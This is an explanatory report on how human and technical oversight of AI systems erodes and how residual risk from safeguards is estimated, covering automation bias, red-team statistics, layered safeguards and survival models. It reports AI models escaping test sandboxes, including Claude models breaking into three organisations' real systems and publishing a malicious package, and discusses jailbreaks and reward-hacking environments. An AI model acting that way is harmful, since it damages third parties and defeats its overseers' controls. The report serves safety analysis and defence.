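The technical tools that reviewers use may weaken too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode and that some of the loss could go unnoticed.

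### Over-reliance on automation

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to check it less. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a wrong instruction without checking other evidence. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both kinds of mistake. Error rates were around 55% when the pilots had the information they needed to notice the problem.

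Improving an AI system can increase the share of cases that end in an uncorrected mistake if reviewers come to trust the system too much. In an invented example, a system makes mistakes in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of them, which leaves uncorrected mistakes in 1% of cases. A new version makes mistakes in only 2% of cases, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 40% of them, so uncorrected mistakes rise to 1.2% of cases. A large enough improvement in the AI would outweigh the decline in review.

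Reviewers who handle alarms can make the opposite mistake and trust the machine too little. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Some faults let the model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how often this happened. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise. Precision matters because if 95 of every 100 flags are false alarms, a reviewer who dismisses one will usually be right.

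### Loss of skill through disuse

A reviewer who relies too much on AI could still find a mistake by looking properly, but one who has lost the necessary skill may miss it even when trying hard. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the judgement that came from writing them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss among doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software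 was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after.

| Examinations | Patients | Share in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. If the software caused the fall, comparing only the last two rows overstates its benefit, because doctors using AI still found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before the clinics bought it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit in this way.

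But the study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which would also happen by chance if their first results had been unusually good.

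The fall was also uneven. The five women among the doctors accounted for about two thirds of it, and the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Some of this could be chance, since we can't learn much about individuals from a study of 19 doctors.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to over-reliance than to lost skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, interprets that study's results as reassuring. The Polish results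 are a good reason to test people without their AI tools, but they don't establish whether skill declines, or how quickly.

### Pressure to save time and money

Even skilled and attentive people may check less when they have too much work. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how this pressure affects a whole organisation. In Rasmussen's model, staff can do their work in many different ways within three limits. Beyond the first, the work costs too much and the company fails. Beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

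Managers demand efficiency, which moves the work away from the limit of what the company can afford. Staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from the limit of how much work they can handle. Both pressures move the work towards the limit of what is safe. Safety campaigns move it back, but only while they continue.

Staff often can't tell how close they are to the safety limit, especially when a system has several safeguards. If one stops working, the others usually prevent an accident, so nobody sees any effect. Rasmussen therefore expected safeguards of this kind to weaken systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. In this section's first example, the reviewers' decline raises the expected number of successful attacks from one a year to two, a change a company could easily miss.

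One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. Different departments had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each trying to save time or money, and none could see the combined effect. Rasmussen concluded from court reports on this accident and others, including Chernobyl and Bhopal, that the cause was a "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident", not a coincidence of independent errors. His evidence comes mainly from organisations that had accidents, so it doesn't show how many others resisted the same pressure. His model also doesn't specify how fast the migration happens, so a company can't use it to calculate when a procedure will fail.

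Anthropic's review of its training environments recently came under this kind of pressure. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each one that the monitors flagged. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The pause was expensive, but it removed the pressure that had overwhelmed the reviewers.

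Sometimes people notice a warning sign and gradually come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Earlier flights had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers analysed it, judged it an acceptable risk and approved further flights. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, so they accepted more damage the next time. Vaughan argued that they were mostly following NASA's rules, so a check for rule-breaking would have found little wrong.

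Suppose a company's rules require staff to review flagged conversations within a day. During a busy month they take three days and nothing bad happens, so three days becomes normal, and later a week does. A month without a known incident is weak evidence that the delay is safe, because serious incidents are rare even when the safeguard isn't working.

### Risk compensation

People may also take more risks because they feel protected. Rasmussen, discussing ships' radar and anti-lock car brakes, argues that a wider safety margin may encourage people to operate closer to the new limit. If the system is also harder to recover once it passes that limit, the wider margin can leave everyone less safe.

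Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. The strongest version of the theory, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde called risk homeostasis, is that people aim for a constant level of risk and eventually cancel out the benefit of a safety device. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had done this in response to car-safety rules. But in 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers had become more careless. The size of the effect probably depends on whether people notice the protection and what they gain by taking more risk.

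The effect can be measured as the share of a safeguard's benefit that people undo by relaxing other precautions. Suppose a new filter cuts the expected number of successful attacks from two a year to one, but the company then reduces its review staff, which raises the number to 1.4. The company has lost 40% of the benefit. At 100%, the filter would not have reduced the risk at all, and above 100%, the risk would be higher than before. To measure this, a company has to test the whole system after staff have adjusted to the new safeguard, because a test of the filter alone would still show the full benefit.

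### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack by asking them to break into simulated computer networks. It removes some of the usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the models can do without them. This is safe only if the models can't reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when they could.

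Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but some machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

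The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, but neither company knew about the open connections until late July. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents within two days. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Looking for the open connection would have been easier than looking for the harm it caused, and Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests would have helped.

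By September, Anthropic had counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. In a wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. That result depends on how reliably Claude recognises such incidents, so it would be stronger if people had also checked a sample.

The episode fits Rasmussen's account better than Vaughan's. Two organisations each had part of the information, and the missing barrier had no visible effect on their work. Nobody had seen the open connection and decided to tolerate it. The barrier may not have weakened over time, because some of these machines may have been online from the start. But the danger of such a mistake grew, because a less capable model would have done less with the connection.

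Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied mainly on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run so they can stop it. It also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that later reviewed Anthropic's wider risk report.

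### Planned reductions in review

A company can also reduce human review deliberately, after collecting evidence that the system needs less of it. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments to adults. The system can choose only from approved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. The company plans to reduce doctors' involvement, according to *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Leib, 2026).

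| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | Not stated |

Reports differ on how often the later reviews happen. Leib writes that doctors review stage 2 cases at least weekly, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly ones in stage 3. To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between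 the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires a document signed by all parties for any change to the safety protocol.

Utah's plan therefore specifies what evidence is needed, who decides and what review will remain. None of this existed for the open connections in Anthropic's tests. The evidence is still limited. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, also with none, the upper limit is about 0.6%. Acne creams are unlikely to cause serious harm that often, but the same targets would be much too weak for a dangerous drug.

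If doctors see the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds, automation bias could also push the agreement rate towards its target without improving the prescriptions. The rate would be better evidence if doctors recorded their own choice first.

An earlier Utah pilot suggests that such targets can delay the relaxation of human review. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Before the launch, the company's data showed that the system agreed with doctors more than 99% of the time, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported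 that doctors agreed with only 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the second comes from a small sample.

The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so doctors disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 65 of every 1,000 cases. According to the state's status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the reported disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctors were still approving every request when the five-month results came out.

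Utah is now considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law under which "meaningful review" means that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. The reviews in Nolla's second and third stages would not meet that definition because they happen afterwards. They can reveal a pattern of mistakes and protect later patients, but they cannot prevent the first mistake.

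### Testing whether a procedure still works

Records of completed reviews show only that the reviews took place. A more direct test of reviewers' performance is to add known harmful cases to their normal work and count how many they catch. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 such seeded cases, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% reliably, a company would need about 200 seeded cases in each period.

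Seeded cases have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Seeding also makes harmful cases more common in the queue, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. The measured detection rate can therefore be too high, especially if staff know when a test is under way.

An audit sample can reveal failures that nobody thought to include in seeded tests. A second reviewer examines some of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose the first finds 40 harmful cases and the second finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The first reviewer therefore caught 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If that rate holds for all harmful cases, there were about 50 in total (40 ÷ 0.8). Together the reviewers found 46, so both missed about four. This estimate works only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same AI tool, they will tend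 to miss the same cases, and the estimate will be too low.

Small audits can take a long time to reveal a decline. Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes mistakes in 2% of them. A doctor reviews a 10% sample and recognises every mistake in it. If the error rate doubles, the doctor should find about four mistakes a month instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. Over six months, the doctor should find about 24 instead of 12, which is much less likely to be chance.

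Loss of skill requires a different test, in which people do the work without AI. The World Economic Forum article recommends that reviewers practice this regularly, as pilots do when they fly without the autopilot, and that they demonstrate they can override the system. Comparing their unaided results with those from before the AI was introduced would show whether they had lost skill, if the cases were similarly difficult. If they do well in unaided tests but miss seeded cases when the AI is on, over-reliance is the more likely problem, and more training in the task may not help.

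## How is residual risk estimated at release?

Before a release, a developer can measure some parts of the residual risk by attacking its own safeguards. It has to rely on expert estimates for the rest, such as how many people will try to cause harm and how long they will persist. The test results are firmer evidence than the estimates, but they support weaker conclusions than they seem to when no attack succeeds.

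### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and the safeguards stop them all. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have missed the requests that would have succeeded. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

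**Upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n**

With 300 requests the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. The same rule gave the 0.3% bound for FAR.AI's 1,000 failed random attacks and the 3% bound for Utah's first 100 patients.

Medical researchers use this rule for the side effects of drugs. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm. The same question matters for AI. FAR.AI's automated grader missed about 24% of real successes, so if a grader like that records no successes in a test, the bound is about 4/n.

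A test with no failures is also weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how well a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, can distinguish one failure rate from another half as high. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no failures shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. After checking eight sets of tests, Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

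Attackers make the problem worse, because the 3/n rule works only if the test requests are independent and resemble those the system will receive. Suppose one random prompt in a million gets past the safeguards. A test of 1,000 random prompts would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds such a prompt will use it every time and may publish it, so the failure rate for real attacks could approach 100%.

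Test prompts are often variations on a few ideas, so they are not independent either. If 1,000 prompts reword ten ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials. The upper bound then rises from 0.3% to 26%.

Testers can also infer little about whole attempts from a bound for single requests. If 0.3% of requests get through and an attacker sends 200 different ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%. To estimate effectiveness as the share of attempts stopped, testers have to imitate whole attempts, which takes far more work than sending prompts.

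Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a harm occurs at a rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. But if the campaign would also break 90% of safe models, its failure to break a model is no evidence either way. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones well.

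Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to calling a system safe because its developer found nothing wrong at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the test planes didn't crash.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A model may refuse a request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. A test that sends each request once would probably record this as a success for the safeguards. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on any one try. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict what will happen when the model receives many more requests:

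1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in a small test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The line then predicts about one in 460 among 10,000 requests and one in 60 among 100,000. Testers who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures.

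Many small probabilities can also add up. If a model receives n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is:

**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)**

If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. A failure is then likely even though no single request works reliably enough to be useful as a jailbreak.

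To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured how likely older Claude models were to produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quicker than sampling and grading whole answers. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest such probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

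Across all test sizes, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. Some misses must therefore have been very large, although many involved probabilities so small that the absolute error hardly mattered. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

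The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed in more than half of its tries.

These forecasts account only for growth in the number of requests. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and nobody adapted their requests to the model's replies. The experiments also covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, whereas popular models handle billions a day. The method therefore suits accidental failures and repetitive misuse better than inventive attacks. Jones and colleagues suggest running it continually on real traffic, which would reduce the error from changes in what users ask.

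### Why the layers cannot simply be multiplied

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several layers of independent, overlapping safeguards. The estimate of residual risk depends heavily on whether the layers are actually independent.

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% of attempts. But suppose half of each layer's misses are the same attempts, perhaps because none of them works well in a certain language. Those shared misses make up 5% of all attempts, and the other misses coincide so rarely that they add only about 0.01 percentage points. Together, the layers let through about 50 times as many attempts as they would if their misses were independent.

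| Share of each layer's misses that all three have in common | Attempts that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

Even a 1% overlap doubles the number of attempts that get through. More layers would not help much if they shared the same weakness. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they always occur together. They compared seven techniques for making AI behave well with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many techniques share the same weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't provide an overlap figure that a developer could use in a calculation.

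*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were AI models acting as judges.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
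|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were less accurate than the second judge but far more useful in combination with the first, because they missed different actions. Making the rules more accurate didn't necessarily help. An extra set of rules for cloud computing reduced the share of actions the rules missed by a fifth, but the AI judges would have stopped all of the additional actions anyway.

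Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, so the true rate of shared misses could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. That range is consistent with the two layers failing independently, but does not prove that they do. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set from subjects they were not designed for. Nobody in the experiment tried to get past the safeguards, and Yang warns that people who know the rules could word a dangerous action to avoid them all. Attackers look for cases that every layer misses, so an overlap measured without attackers is probably too low.

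Layers that work in unrelated ways can still miss the same attempts, because some attempts are harder to recognise. Suppose 90% of attempts are easy to detect and 10% are hard, and that each of two filters misses 1% of the easy ones and 91% of the hard ones. Each filter then misses 10% of all attempts. If their errors were independent overall, both would miss 1% of attempts. If their errors are independent only within each group, both miss 8.3%. Yang estimates that differences in difficulty account for between 32% and 62% of the overlap between AI judges, depending on the measure used.

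The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems wrote 48 versions of the same program using 23 models, and many versions failed in the same way. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A company that replaces two older AI filters with better ones should therefore measure the new pair's joint misses.

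Developers are tempted to multiply the layers' separate miss rates because testing the layers together takes many more attempts. A few hundred attempts are enough to show that one layer misses about 10%, but showing that three layers together miss no more than 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Testers can save some effort by testing each layer only on what gets past the ones before it. Multiplying those miss rates is correct however much the layers' misses overlap. The earlier example of human reviewers used such a rate, since the 75% they caught was a share of what the filter had missed.

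### From red-team time to expected harm

Expected harm depends on how persistent attackers are, as well as on what gets through the safeguards. Some attackers will give up when a model refuses, while others will spend weeks looking for a way around the refusal. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore treat safeguards as a source of delay. Their "uplift model" estimates how many people would abandon a harmful project because of the delay. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the model as a way to connect test results with release decisions.

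The model covers novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Members of a red team try to get useful answers from the protected model. The developer plots the number of requests each member has fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
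3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.
4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

The red team should be at least as skilled and well equipped as the novices, or the measured times will be too long. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying testers for successful attacks and not giving them shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer a smooth release.

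The model then combines the measured times with experts' estimates, using these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage per successful attempt.
- f(t) describes willingness to spend time, meaning how the attempts are distributed by the time t that people invest in them.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after time t with no AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one.
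- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected assistant.
- E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. It varies from person to person.

The four equations are:

**(1) Uplift = R_post − R_none**

**(2) R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt**

**(3) R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt**

**(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

Equation 1 defines uplift as the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. The integrals in equations 2 and 3 average the chance of success over everyone who tries, whether they stop early or continue for months. Equation 4 accounts for the safeguards. A person who needs r requests would spend r/Q days with the unprotected assistant, and would need E(r) more days to reach the same chance of success with the protected one.

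The paper's equation 2 contains p_pre instead of p_none. This appears to be a misprint, because the paper defines R_none as the risk with no assistant. The printed equation instead subtracts the risk of the assistant without safeguards. Uplift could then never be positive, because safeguards can only delay success and p_post is therefore never higher than p_pre.

The model rests on six assumptions:

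1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant, but also spend time evading safeguards.
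6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. That will be harder for some assumptions than for others. A more helpful assistant may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, so the number of attempts may not be fixed. Attackers also share what they learn, so one published jailbreak can reduce E(r) for everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teams to keep working after release, and they simulate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. They acknowledge that the approach suits slow projects better than harms that need only a few requests.

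### A worked example

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the equations work. Suppose every novice who completes ten days of requests succeeds, and nobody succeeds earlier. This ignores the two-week minimum in the first assumption. Suppose also that the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, so the share who persist for at least t days is e^(−t/20), and that the same project takes 60 days without AI.

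| Situation | Days needed | Successes per 100 attempts | Uplift per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 5.0 | |
| Unprotected assistant | 10 | 60.7 | 55.7 |
| Safeguards that take 1 day to evade | 11 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Safeguards that take 20 days to evade | 30 | 22.3 | 17.3 |

If evasion takes 20 days, the risk is 22.3 ÷ 60.7, or 37% of its unprotected level, so the safeguards are 63% effective by the first section's definition. If evasion takes one day, the risk is 95% of its unprotected level, and the safeguards are 5% effective.

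Safeguards that take one day to evade will seldom stop someone who is prepared to spend weeks on a project. They might still look strong in an ordinary test, because they could block every harmful request in a benchmark and most of a tester's first attempts. AISI's expert needed seven hours, about one working day, to find a universal jailbreak, and a novice who copied it would need even less time.

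Using the average evasion time can also substantially understate the risk. Suppose half of the novices find a published jailbreak immediately and the other half need 40 days. The average is still 20 days, but the risk is now 57% of its unprotected level instead of 37%, because the safeguards don't delay the first half. This is why Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a distribution rather than a single number.

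### How far to trust the numbers

The example's percentages depend heavily on how patient attackers are, which a developer can't measure in a red-team test. If attackers keep trying for an average of 100 days instead of 20, safeguards that take 20 days to evade leave 82% of the unprotected risk. If the average is five days, they leave about 2%.

The most persistent people matter most when the safeguards are strong. If evasion takes 100 days, 0.7% of the unprotected risk remains under the original exponential distribution. Now suppose that 90% of novices have a mean of 10 days and the other 10% have a mean of 110. The overall mean is still 20 days, but 8.7% of the unprotected risk remains, nearly all of it from the persistent minority. Experts who agree about the average novice could therefore disagree by a factor of more than ten about how much risk remains.

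Clymer and colleagues call their method a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when the conclusion depends on its details, but they think an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. Cautious inputs reduce the danger of underestimating the risk, but if every input is pessimistic, the model may produce false alarms that burden companies unnecessarily.

Murray and colleagues make a stronger case for numerical estimates. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, its makers know they have to revise it. With numbers, experts can also see where they disagree, and regulators can set limits. American aviation rules, for instance, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

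The same group, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The researchers broke each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed them and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

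The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each input and calculates the resulting risk. This produces a range instead of a single figure. Suppose each of four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four are wrong in the same direction, that factor could reach 81. They allowed for this by drawing all the inputs in a given run from the same expert, since someone who expects more attackers may also expect more damage.

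The simulations suggested that the best AI available in late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the one scenario that both human experts and the language model assessed, the experts' estimates implied a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers therefore advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful.

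The two models also leave out different things. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on safeguards, while the cybercrime model assumes that attackers can use AI without restriction. It leaves out safeguards because determined attackers could already get past most of them, but its makers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access. A developer could try to estimate this probability from the time a red team needs to get past the safeguards, as in the worked example. However, the nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to state espionage, and a delay that discourages a novice with $30,000 may not deter an intelligence agency.

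## How can a safeguard's decline be modelled?

A developer needs to estimate a safeguard's effectiveness at release and forecast how it will decline in order to decide how often to retest the safeguard or how quickly staff must be able to repair it. Reliability engineers make such forecasts for valves, alarms and aircraft systems. AI developers can use the same equations, but they have far less data.

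### Sudden failure at a constant rate

The simplest model describes a safeguard that works until it suddenly fails, for example because someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Its hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that a safeguard which still works will fail. If λ stays the same, the chance that the safeguard still works at time t is:

**S(t) = e^(−λt)**

The average life is 1/λ. Suppose that safeguards last six months on average, so λ is 1/6 per month. About 61% of them still work after three months, and 14% after a year. Half fail within 4.2 months, which is less than the average because a few last much longer.

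Under a constant hazard, a safeguard's chance of failing doesn't depend on its age, so one that has worked for a year has the same 61% chance of lasting another three months as a new one. This assumption is a reasonable starting point if finding a jailbreak is mostly luck and neither attackers nor defenders are getting better.

Kundalia and Kavida (2025), in *AI Asset Survival in the Age of Exponential Tech*, propose survival curves for AI systems that businesses run themselves, such as fraud detectors. They point out that these systems usually get worse gradually, so before drawing a curve, a company must choose the level of performance below which a system counts as having failed because it is no longer fit for use. For a safety filter, the level might be 80% effectiveness. Their proposal is conceptual and does not fit any curves to data.

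The company also has to count the safeguards that haven't failed. Suppose it follows ten safeguards for six months, and four of them fail after an average of three months. If the hazard is constant, the right estimate of the failure rate is the four failures divided by all the months of working life observed, which is 4 × 3 + 6 × 6 = 48. This gives one failure per 12 months of working life, or an average life of 12 months. Averaging only the four failures would ignore the six safeguards that still work and give an average life of three months.

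Researchers have applied survival models to language models, but over much shorter spans. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measured how many turns of a hostile conversation a model survived before it became inconsistent. The median was about four turns in the conversations that drifted most and about eight, the study's maximum, in those that drifted least. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates a lower bound on how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. The bound holds at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Neither study measures time in months, so neither shows how long a safeguard lasts after release.

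### A hazard that rises or falls

The hazard may rise because attackers' tools improve or more people join the search. It may also fall, if people find the easy jailbreaks first and the developer fixes them. The Weibull distribution covers both cases with one extra number, the shape k:

**S(t) = e^(−(t/η)^k)**

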